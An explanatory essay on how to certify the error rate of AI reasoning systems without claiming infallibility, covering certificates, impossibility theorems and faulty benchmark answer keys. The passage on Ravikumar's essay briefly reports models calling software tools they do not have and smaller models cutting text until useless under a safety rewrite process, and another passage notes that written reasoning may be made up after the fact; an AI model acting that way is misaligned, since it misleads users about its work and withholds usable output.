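# Certifying the reliability of AI reasoning without claiming infallibility

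## Reliability, error and certification

In engineering, certifying a machine means stating in writing, based on tests, how often it may fail and under what conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, works to a very low but nonzero target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure in its survey of how safety-critical industries treat failure.

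Testers can apply the same practice to AI systems that solve problems in mathematics and logic. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers piece by piece. Their output usually depends partly on chance, so a model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. A test can support a limited claim about such a model, for instance that it gives wrong answers at most 1% of the time on problems of a certain kind, with 95% confidence. Infallibility is a much stronger claim, since it means that the system never gives a wrong answer to any question in a stated domain.

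### Tasks, answers, proofs and errors

A reasoning task consists of a problem whose solution follows from its statement by logic or calculation, and a rule for deciding whether an attempt has succeeded. For example, the problem might be "Find all real numbers x with x² − 5x + 6 = 0", with the rule that an attempt succeeds only if it gives exactly 2 and 3. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial, and describes running several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run.

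Some tasks require only a short answer, such as a number or "valid" or "invalid", while others require a proof, an argument that shows why a statement must be true. Short answers are easier to check because a tester can compare them with a key. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an OpenAI model's attempts at ten research-level problems that called for complete proofs, and notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

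The definition of a proof is itself in dispute. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the one David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A theorem is provable if it is the last statement in such a sequence. Mathematicians rarely write proofs this way. They write prose that skips most of the steps and trust the reader to fill them in.

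*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) rejects the formal picture altogether. It argues that a proof is a message between people, and that a theorem becomes credible only after other mathematicians have read, attacked and used it. The two computer scientists first argued this in 1979, with Alan Perlis. Their account of how errors in prose proofs come to light is persuasive. But counting errors requires a verdict that does not depend on who read the argument, and only Hilbert's definition provides one.

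An error is an output that fails the task's rule for success, and the tester has to choose that rule. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is the right answer reached by an invalid method. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would count this as a failure of reasoning, and they would count it as a success when a system notices a gap in its own argument and declines to answer. Their standard is stricter than a comparison of final answers and takes far more work to apply, since somebody must judge every step. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be made up after the fact. Grading only final answers takes less work but supports a weaker claim. Either choice is defensible if the tester makes it before the test and writes it down.

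### What reliability is and what it is not

Reliability is how often a system's answers are correct over a stated population of tasks under stated conditions. Capability is whether the system can solve a problem at all, even if only once in many attempts. Anthropic's guide uses "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for capability, and "pass^k", the chance that all k succeed, for reliability. If a model solves a task three times in four and its attempts are independent, it has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of three successes (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). Over ten attempts, pass@k is practically 100% and pass^k is below 6%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a mathematician looking for one good idea, while a bank that runs the same calculation for every customer needs a high pass^k.

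Developers have mostly focused on capability. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes what usually happens to a test. Models start below 50% and climb to 90 or 95%, and then researchers attribute the remaining failures to faulty questions and move on to something harder. Vendrow and colleagues removed or corrected the faulty questions they found in fifteen such tests. Many of the failures had come from those questions, but on most of the fifteen tests no model of January 2025 had a perfect score. In one question, a person stirs coffee with a pen and then "it" fills with ink. Most of the models, including some of the best at the time, could not say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Vendrow and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's capabilities frontier, the hardest tasks it can do, from its reliability frontier, the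 hardest tasks it does consistently without error. The two can be very different, as with a pocket calculator, which has almost no capability by these standards but is more reliable within its small range than any of the models they tested.

Consistency is narrower than reliability because it measures only whether a system gets the same result each time. Rabanser and colleagues treat it as one of four parts of reliability and score each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the system always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the system solves it half the time. A high score is therefore desirable only when the system also has a high rate of correct answers.

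Consistency gives a user information that an average score does not. *New Report*, an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One set was about small tables of data, and the other was about whether logical arguments were valid. A model's results varied less from one run to the next on the table questions than on the logic questions. Asking again is therefore more likely to expose a mistake about logic than one about a table, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes about tables.

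A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A system that is often wrong can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is low enough to match its accuracy. No score on a finite sample can establish that a system is infallible, because an infallible system would have to be right every time.

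### The parts of a certificate

Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence. For reasoning systems it helps to divide these further. A certificate, in the sense used here, is a written claim that names the system version, the task population, what counts as an error, a bound on the error rate and the confidence in that bound. The task population is the full range of problems to which the claim is meant to apply. Here is a certificate for an invented model:

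1. System: Quadrant 2.1, in the build of 3 November 2026, with default settings, no calculator or web access, and one attempt per problem.
2. Task population: all pairs of linear equations in two unknowns, ax + by = c and dx + ey = f, where the six coefficients are whole numbers from −20 to 20. Every pair is equally likely, and the wording of the question is fixed.
3. Error: a final answer that differs from the exact solution, or that fails to say so when there is no solution or more than one. A refusal to answer counts as an error. The working does not count.
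4. Error bound: at most 1 wrong answer in 100.
5. Confidence: 95%.

The population holds 41⁶ problems, about 4.75 billion, which is too many to test, so the tester draws 300 at random and finds no errors. A model with a 1% error rate would pass this test slightly less than 5% of the time, which is the basis for the certificate's 95% confidence level. Anyone who doubts the certificate can draw 300 new problems and run them on the same build. Ten errors in that sample would be strong evidence that the bound is false.

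The claim can no longer be refuted if any of these parts is missing. If the version is left out, the developer can answer every bad result by saying that the critic tested an older or newer build. Pan and colleagues also point out that a change of prompt, model or tool may invalidate earlier evidence, so an undated claim about "Quadrant" has no settled evidence to support it.

Without a defined population, the claim is only that "Quadrant is reliable at algebra". If a critic finds a cubic equation that the model gets wrong, and the developer replies that the claim was never meant to cover cubics, the claim is too vague to settle the dispute. A defined population also matters statistically. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized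 accuracy carries more uncertainty because it must account for chance in which questions the tester drew. The model's score on the 300 problems is evidence about the other 4.75 billion only if the population is defined and the 300 were drawn from it at random.

A reliability claim needs an error criterion, a bound on the error rate and a confidence level. Without an error criterion, one tester may accept Quadrant's answer "x = 0.33" where the exact value is 1/3 while another rejects it, so the same 300 transcripts yield two error rates. Without a bound, "rarely errs" is compatible with almost any result. The confidence level looks like the most dispensable part, but leaving it out is the easiest omission to abuse. A developer could then announce "at most one error in a hundred" after ten correct answers in a row, even though a model that is wrong one time in five will produce such a run about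 11% of the time.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators define precisely and in advance what they measure, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. The limits are severe for Quadrant, whose certificate does not cover three unknowns, word problems, or the same equations in French.

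### Certifying a reasoner and certifying a result

Quadrant's certificate covers only the system that produces the answers. It lets a user expect no more than about ten wrong answers in the next thousand, but not identify which ones are wrong. Someone who needs to know whether a particular theorem is true can check the proof. If the proof is sound, the theorem holds, even if the system that produced it fails 99 times in 100.

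To certify a reasoner, testers usually start with a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with an answer key or another way to score answers. The tasks are a sample from a larger population, though benchmark makers seldom draw them at random. A grader, which can be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model, then decides whether each output is correct. Anthropic's guide describes programs as fast but liable to fail when a correct answer takes an unexpected form, AI models as flexible but in need of calibration against people, and people as the best standard but slow and expensive. The International Network also asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample.

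Mathematicians increasingly certify results with a proof assistant, software that checks a proof written in a formal language step by step. A small core of the software, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) names Lean as the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The research group Epoch AI finds Lean attractive for testing because checking prose proofs takes enormous labor, while a program can check a Lean proof, and the verdict is trustworthy so long as somebody has translated the problem into Lean correctly.

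Epoch AI has assembled 68 open problems with Lean statements, so that the proof assistant can grade AI systems' attempts to solve them. This test combines the two kinds of certification, because each accepted proof certifies a result and the number of accepted proofs is evidence about the reasoner. That number does not measure how often the same system asserts something false when no proof assistant checks its output.

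### More mathematics than experts can read

Both kinds of certification became urgent in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large body of new mathematical results from an internal model, many with Lean versions of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The average result had taken the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of some 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model.

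This is an astonishing display of capability, but it is much harder to use as evidence of reliability. The share of problems with a published result, about 9%, measures how often the model made progress, and failing to solve a famous open problem is hardly an error in the sense that matters to a reader. The relevant rate is the share of published proofs that are wrong. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others by 10 October, and they considered this normal for frontier mathematics. Those numbers are a minimum, since they include only the mistakes already found, and very few people had read the papers.

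Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, the day after the release, that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for many years, and found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help. The proof came with a Lean certificate, so people had grounds to believe the theorem well before anyone understood the proof.

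Formal proofs have also become too long for people to read in full. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days.

DeMillo and Lipton see all this as a reason for mathematicians to refuse to sort through it. They say the cost of producing arguments has fallen to zero while human attention remains finite. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost of an average result at between $100 and $1,000, so zero is an exaggeration. But the imbalance is real, because an expert may need weeks to digest what the model wrote in an afternoon. DeMillo and Lipton add that a proof nobody can read is useless even if it is correct. Neither kind of certificate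 addresses that objection, because it is about understanding.

A reader who only wants to know whether a result is true is in a better position, but sometimes only slightly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that around 45% of the 722 papers had some Lean code attached by mid-November. Three of the papers without any had been retracted because of a sign error. For the other papers without Lean code, a reader who cannot spend weeks checking a proof has little to go on except how often the model that wrote them is right.

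## The case against claiming infallibility

In a small enough domain, a claim of infallibility can be true. A program that adds two single digits has only 100 possible inputs, and anyone can check them all. Even for the 4.75 billion pairs of equations in the Quadrant example, a short ordinary program can be right every time, because a mathematician can prove that its formula works for every pair. The arguments against infallibility are about more general systems, which accept a wide range of questions and answer every one.

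### Turing's remark

Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument in *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), a talk about a computer he was designing. He was answering an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine, which was that a mathematician seems to have an ability no machine can have. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built for that job must leave some formulas undecided. According to the objection, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually.

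Turing replied that the comparison was unfair. An engineer could make the machine answer every time, at the risk of some wrong answers, and mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques. People overlook those blunders but would not excuse the machine's. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He added that several theorems show almost exactly this, but they leave open how much intelligence a machine may show if no one claims it is infallible.

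A standard example of such a theorem is about the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Suppose a machine answers every question of this kind. Someone can then write a program that runs the machine on the program's own code, then stops if the machine predicts it will run forever and runs forever if the machine predicts it will stop. The machine is wrong about that program, so no machine can both answer every such question and always be right.

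Turing's remark needs the further premise that an intelligent machine must attempt questions for which it has no safe method, because a machine could otherwise stay silent on the hard cases. Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* supports this premise with a story about the mathematician Gauss as a schoolboy. When a teacher set the sum 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, Gauss wrote down 483 at once, presumably by using a formula for evenly spaced numbers. Turing then imagined a longer sum that looks just as regular but has 112 in place of 111. Gauss might have used the formula again and got the sum wrong, while slower pupils who added term by term would have got it right. The story makes the premise plausible but does not prove it, since a more careful Gauss could have checked the spacing first.

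Turing therefore called for machines to be tested fairly. He argued that a machine should have training and contact with people, as a human mathematician does, and that testers should forgive it the occasional mistake. He was stricter about numerical work, where he wanted error bounds based on proved inequalities and thought that statistical estimates from repeated runs left much in doubt.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

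No program solves the halting problem, so a machine that has to answer every case will get some wrong. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) identifies a less expected limit. Even when a program can solve a set of problems, it can fail if it must also handle every way of wording them.

A machine reasons consistently, in their definition, if it always gives an answer and, whenever it answers one wording of a problem correctly, it also answers every equivalent wording correctly. People do this routinely. If Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm, they will say Lisa is taller, whatever the wording of the question.

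In the theorem, the wordings differ in how they describe numbers. A question can give one half as "1/2" or as a computer program that prints the number to any desired accuracy. Two questions are equivalent if their descriptions produce the same numbers. This notion of paraphrase is much broader than the everyday one because it includes long, convoluted programs that nobody would use to state a quantity.

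The theorem assumes very little about the machine, which can be any computer program with unlimited time and memory, however its developers built or trained it. It must accept questions of any length and answer all of them. Bastounis and colleagues defend the unlimited length by arguing that a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of 000…01 however many zeros it had. This is an idealization, because a real person or machine would run out of time.

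The problems come from linear programming, basis pursuit and LASSO, which are three families of optimization problems. Linear programming finds the quantities that minimize a total while satisfying some equations. The other two are standard methods for finding simple solutions to equations or simple fits to data. The theorem covers infinitely many collections of these problems, though not all, and the answers need only be accurate to within 0.1.

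A version of their chemotherapy example with slightly different numbers shows how the proof works. A patient needs a total dose of 0.2 units from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per minute. The problem is to find how many minutes of each will give the dose in the shortest total time. The solution is to use only the faster treatment. If both rates are 1/2, any split that adds up to 0.4 minutes is equally good.

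If each problem in the collection comes in just one wording, some program answers all of them correctly. But every program that answers all the wordings is wrong on infinitely many of them. To find a question that a given machine gets wrong, Bastounis and colleagues build it out of the machine's own code:

1. The question describes a₁ and a₂ by means of two short programs, which contain a copy of the machine.
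2. To give a rate to within 2⁻ⁿ, these programs run the machine on this very question for n steps. If it has not answered by then, they give both rates as 1/2.
3. If the machine has answered, at step t, with something close to "0.4 minutes of the second treatment only", the programs lower a₂ by 4⁻ᵗ. The first treatment is now faster, so the machine is wrong.
4. If the machine has given any other answer, the programs lower a₁ by 4⁻ᵗ. The right answer is now "the second treatment only", so the machine is wrong again.

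The programs always stay within their stated accuracy. They return 1/2 until the machine answers, and the later change of 4⁻ᵗ is smaller than the allowed margin. The machine can read the whole question, including the trap, but this does not help because the correct answer depends on its output.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that solving their problems is strictly easier than working out which wordings are equivalent. For example, if the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times a₁, a machine can answer "zero" without knowing which number a₁ is. Their problems are also strictly easier than the halting problem, but they are still too hard for a machine that must always answer.

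The example also shows that whether an answer counts as an error depends heavily on the rule for success. If the machine takes 20 steps to answer, the two rates differ by less than two parts in a trillion, so the "wrong" treatment plan takes practically the same time as the right one. A tester who scored the total treatment time instead of the exact split would accept either plan. The theorem is correct, but the error in this example wouldn't matter to a doctor.

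### What "I don't know" makes possible

A machine can escape the paradox if it is allowed to decline to answer. For the two treatments, it can compute both rates more and more accurately until one is clearly larger, then give its answer with a proof. If it reaches a time limit first, it outputs "I don't know". It is never wrong, and it can answer any question in which the rates differ, given a long enough time limit. If the rates are equal, any split would be correct, but the machine always outputs "I don't know" because no finite amount of checking can distinguish equal rates from very slightly different ones.

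The machine needs a time limit after which it gives up. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, without one, no program can work out for itself exactly which of these questions have a single right answer.

They also prove that a second program cannot reliably catch the first one's errors. Even a checker that makes random choices cannot have a better than even chance of being right on every question. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers. This does not rule out a certificate with 95% confidence, which involves a different probability. The theorem concerns the checker's chance of being right on each question, including the worst, and that chance comes from the checker's own random choices. The certificate's 95% comes from the random choice of test questions, and it supports a limit on the share of questions that a system gets wrong. A system can meet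 that limit and still fail on the questions in the theorem.

### Worst cases and error rates

Theorems like this one establish that failures exist, but not how often users will meet them. Bastounis and colleagues give an explicit construction in the programming language MATLAB, where the failing question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the machine's own code, including every file the code depends on. For a large language model, those files would include billions of numerical parameters, so nobody will send such a question by accident. Bastounis and colleagues also expect much shorter failures, since the question only has to include the code that handles arithmetic, but it is unclear how anyone would separate that code from the rest of a language model.

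The paper shows ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced solving one dosage problem and failing another. The theorem does not explain these mistakes, since some other program could answer both questions correctly.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove a broader result. Language models cannot learn every computable function, so a model used as a general problem solver will inevitably hallucinate, or produce false but plausible output. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this and prove a slightly stronger version. They show that correct answers can be assigned to questions in such a way that every possible program errs on infinitely many questions.

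The argument relies on the fact that all possible programs can be put in a list. One can then go through the questions one by one, each time picking a program from the list and declaring its answer wrong. If one returns to every program infinitely often, every program has infinitely many wrong answers. But "correct" answers chosen this way have no connection with arithmetic or facts about the world.

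Suzuki and colleagues point out that an infinite set of errors can have a very small probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A system that is wrong on every question numbered above 20 makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one less than once in a million questions. They prove that, with enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be, developers can make the probability of a hallucination as small as they like. They infer that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the method is to blame, not the inevitability theorem.

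This is a good answer to anyone who blames a chatbot's mistake on the theorem. But it concerns what is possible in principle and gives no error rate for any existing model, which only a test can establish. It also assumes that questions arrive with fixed probabilities, and a person deliberately searching for failures does not choose questions that way.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, uses the Consistent Reasoning Paradox to argue for calibrated abstention, in which a model declines to answer when its chance of being right is too low. The essay also draws on two experimental findings. In one, training models to reason made them more likely to call software tools that they did not have. In the other, smaller models cut a text until it was useless when a safety process required them to rewrite parts of it. Ravikumar holds that abstention is the remedy in all three cases,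 and that benchmarks should give some credit for declining.

Ravikumar concedes that current language models do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because nobody has shown that they reason consistently in the formal sense. The essay also distinguishes practical abstention from the theorem's "I don't know". A model that answers whenever it is at least 90% confident will sometimes be wrong, while the theorem's machine answers only when it is certain to be right. Given these concessions, the theorem supports Ravikumar's proposal mainly by analogy, and the case for the proposal depends on the experiments.

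If a model always answers but does not reason consistently, by definition it gets some problem right in one wording and wrong in another. The first concession therefore does not support a claim of infallibility.

### Gödel's theorem and self-certification

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that a large class of formal systems cannot prove their own soundness, so a developer cannot use such a proof to avoid testing. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, no consistent system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The theorem requires that a program be able to recognize the axioms and that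 the arithmetic include both addition and multiplication. Since a sound system is always consistent, a system that cannot prove its consistency cannot prove its soundness either.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* sets out the proof. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that the system, T, proves to be equivalent to "T does not prove G".

1. If T is consistent, it does not prove G. A proof of G would let T also prove "T proves G", since checking a proof is a mechanical task. But G is equivalent to the opposite, so T would contradict itself.
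2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to carry out within T. So T proves "if T is consistent, then T does not prove G".
3. Suppose T also proves "T is consistent". It follows that T proves "T does not prove G", and therefore proves G.
4. By step 1, T is inconsistent.

An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent. So even if a consistent system could prove its own consistency, someone who doubted the system would learn nothing from the proof, just as a court learns nothing when a suspected liar swears to be honest.

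Martin Löb's 1955 theorem extends this to individual claims. T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only if it already proves A. So T cannot provide a general guarantee for its future proofs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that these limits apply only to proofs inside the system. Mathematicians can convincingly prove many systems consistent from outside, but those proofs rely on assumptions of their own. For example, they can add "ZFC is consistent" as a new axiom to ZFC, the standard axioms for mathematics. The stronger system proves that ZFC is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency, so it needs another axiom, and so on without end. Anyone who doubts ZFC has no reason to trust the stronger systems.

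Consistency is also weaker than truth. Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If it is consistent, then adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces another consistent system.

A sound system remains sound even if it cannot prove that it is, so Gödel's theorem does not imply that every system makes mistakes. The theorem applies directly to the logic of a proof assistant, which cannot prove its own consistency. The assistant's software may also have faults. The theorem does not apply in the same way to a language model, which does not derive its answers from a fixed list of axioms. But an unreliable model can output "I am never wrong" as easily as a reliable one, so the claim is not evidence that a model is reliable.

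### Answering only with a proof

A system can avoid both the paradox and the need to prove its own reliability if it asserts a statement only after a separate checker has accepted a proof of it. The system searches for a proof of the statement or of its negation, reports the one it finds, and gives no answer if it finds neither. Such a system makes no false assertions if the axioms are true, the checker works, and the formal statement means what the user meant.

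Questions that the axioms leave open need not cause errors either. The usual axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, do not settle the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. As Suzuki and colleagues note, an acceptable answer is that the hypothesis "can be neither proved nor disproved under ZFC".

A system that answers only when it has a proof can leave many questions unanswered. It would not have answered about nine in ten of the open problems that OpenAI gave its model in 2026. The answers to many practical questions, such as which treatment a patient would prefer, cannot be proved mathematically.

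A system can also avoid ever being wrong by refusing to answer. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never gives a wrong answer, and Bastounis and colleagues call it entirely reliable but not particularly useful. A claim that a system is never wrong therefore means little without its coverage, the share of questions it answers. The Quadrant certificate addresses this by counting a refusal as an error.

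### The preface paradox

A high rate of correct answers does not make a system infallible. In 1965, the philosopher David Makinson described an author who has checked every statement in a book and believes each one. The author still writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, because long books almost always do. Each belief is reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

One can be confident in each of a system's answers and still expect at least one of them to be wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, each with a 99.9% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. The same calculation applies to a 1,000-step proof in which each step has a 99.9% chance of being valid.

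Safely claiming "no errors" requires far higher accuracy, even for a batch of 1,000 answers. At 99.99% accuracy per answer, the chance of at least one error is still almost 10%. To be 95% sure that all 1,000 answers are right, a user would need each to be right about 99.995% of the time, or one error in roughly 20,000 answers. A claim of infallibility covers an unlimited number of answers, and at any fixed error rate above zero, the chance of a perfect record approaches zero as independent answers accumulate.

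Errors are often not independent, because the same misunderstanding can spoil many answers at once. If a set of 1,000 answers contains one error on average, the chance of at least one error could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the errors cluster.

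## Building a test whose questions and answer key can be trusted

Quadrant, the invented model in the sample certificate, is unusually easy to test. A short program can draw pairs of equations at random and solve each pair exactly, which gives the tester a fair sample and a correct answer key with almost no effort. Most kinds of reasoning have no such program, so people have to write the questions and work out the answers, and they make mistakes.

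### What a benchmark needs

A benchmark score can support a certificate only if the benchmark defines the population of tasks it covers and its questions represent that population. The questions must be new to the model, and each must have one defensible answer. To compare systems, the questions must also be hard enough to distinguish them.

A review of 445 benchmark papers from 2018 to 2024, with input from 29 experts, found weaknesses in almost all of them, according to The Decoder's *Most LLM benchmarks are flawed, casting doubt on AI progress metrics*. The review, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), advises benchmark makers to define what they want to measure and measure only that. This is difficult even in mathematics. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard problems, requires the model to submit its answer as a small Python program that runs within 30 seconds, according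 to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A model that solves the problem but writes a faulty program gets no points.

Representative sampling is even rarer. Epoch AI assembled 68 open problems with Lean statements from a list of 652. Bloom picked the most interesting and difficult ones, which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call "a very personal and subjective judgement" in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so a single new idea might settle several problems at once. A model's success rate on the 68 is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate on all 652.

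Those problems are also too hard to separate today's systems well. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, with $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of the problems, and the others resolved none. A test on which every system scores 100% also fails to rank them, but a certificate does not require a ranking. If customers will set easy problems, the test should consist of easy problems, and a perfect score is a good result.

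### How wrong keys limit the claim

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A perfect reasoner would score 95%, because the grader would mark its correct answers to those 50 questions as errors. A reasoner that errs on 1% of questions would score about 94%. A 5% error rate in the key is realistic. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched an expert re-annotation to 5,984 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and found that 374 of them (6.25%) were flagged as faulty.

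A tester who knew the exact share of wrong keys could correct for it. Let w be that share, e the reasoner's true error rate and s its score. If errors are no more common on the questions with wrong keys, and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key, then

s = (1 − w)(1 − e).

With s = 0.94 and w = 0.05, e is about 1%. But testers usually have only an estimate of w. If its true value could be anywhere from 4% to 6%, a score of 94% fits any error rate from zero to about 2%, so it can't establish a rate of 1%. Quadrant's certificate was even more sensitive to wrong keys, because it required a perfect record on 300 questions, which a single wrong key would have spoiled.

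A score above 95% on this benchmark would be suspicious, because the reasoner must have reproduced some of the wrong answers in the key. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or it may have seen the key during training.

The practical remedy is to check by hand every question on which the model and the key disagree. If the model scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions, that means checking 50 questions instead of all 1,000. This method catches every right answer that the grader marked wrong, but it misses any question on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

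Some faults in a test don't come from anyone's reasoning. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a problem whose written solution gives 6 while the key has 12, because the program that built the key copied the wrong number from the solution. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* lists ambiguous questions and wrong keys alongside grading faults, such as rejecting "4.00" when the key has "4".

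### Platinum benchmarks

In early 2025, Vendrow and colleagues introduced "platinum benchmarks", tests cleaned carefully enough that a score of 100% is attainable. They gave questions from fifteen older tests to several leading models and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected the key when only the key was wrong, and removed questions that were themselves flawed.

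One question in a set of school word problems begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and then asks how many bags there were, but the answer key gives 2. In another, the number of cattle stalls changes from ten to twenty halfway through. A third asks about a curve but omits the equations that define it. One reading comprehension question is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", and the team found problems with up to 30% of the questions in tests of this kind.

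The team estimated that 5% of the questions in GSM8K, another set of school word problems, were faulty, which is about the share that leading models got wrong. On most of the fifteen tests, faulty questions explained more than half of the failures, but some of the real failures formed a pattern. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. An answer key with many mistakes can hide a defect like this for years, because few people look closely at the last few percent of questions that models get wrong.

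For the models of late 2026, unlike those of January 2025, disagreement with an old key is often a sign that the key is wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on work by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in every one. One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer in the key was that both fall, but the models gave the standard textbook answer, that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

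An earlier expert review had corrected 85 answers in this set's key, and Yue and Vance corrected 29 more. At least 114 answers, or 2.1%, were therefore wrong, not counting questions with other faults. Scored against the original key, a perfect reasoner would appear to err more than twice as often as a 1% certificate allows.

### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

Harder questions are more likely to have wrong answer keys, because fewer people can check them. More than 60 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath, and other experts reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Even after this unusually careful preparation, second reviews of a random subsample found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction.

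That estimate was far too low for the finished benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A new version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set and 12 in Tier 4, a smaller set of exceptionally hard ones. It removed 5 from the main set and 7 from Tier 4, leaving 338.

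The 2024 estimate covered an earlier and smaller collection of problems, but this can hardly explain an eightfold difference. A more likely reason is that checking an answer properly takes a lot of work. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, so a reviewer will be tempted to read the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently, and a plausible solution can be wrong. Estimates of how many answer keys are wrong therefore need checking too.

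If all 147 faults had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect solver would have scored 58% on the old version. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some faults may have been harmless, but nobody could have inferred a small error rate from the old scores. The old rankings are also questionable, because some points depended on whether a model guessed what the author meant. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models correctly solved a public problem as printed, but the printed statement contained an error. The site systems-analysis.ru cautions that scores from the old and new versions may not be comparable.

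Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions in many subjects, had similar problems. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring, so not every repaired question had a wrong answer key.

One of the repaired questions is about speeding up a language model by having one model draft text and another accept or reject each piece. The chance of acceptance depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give the piece. The question was how likely the second model is to accept a piece if the two models are identical. The ratio is then exactly 1, so the second model always accepts. The answer in the original key was "less than 1" because its author was thinking of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

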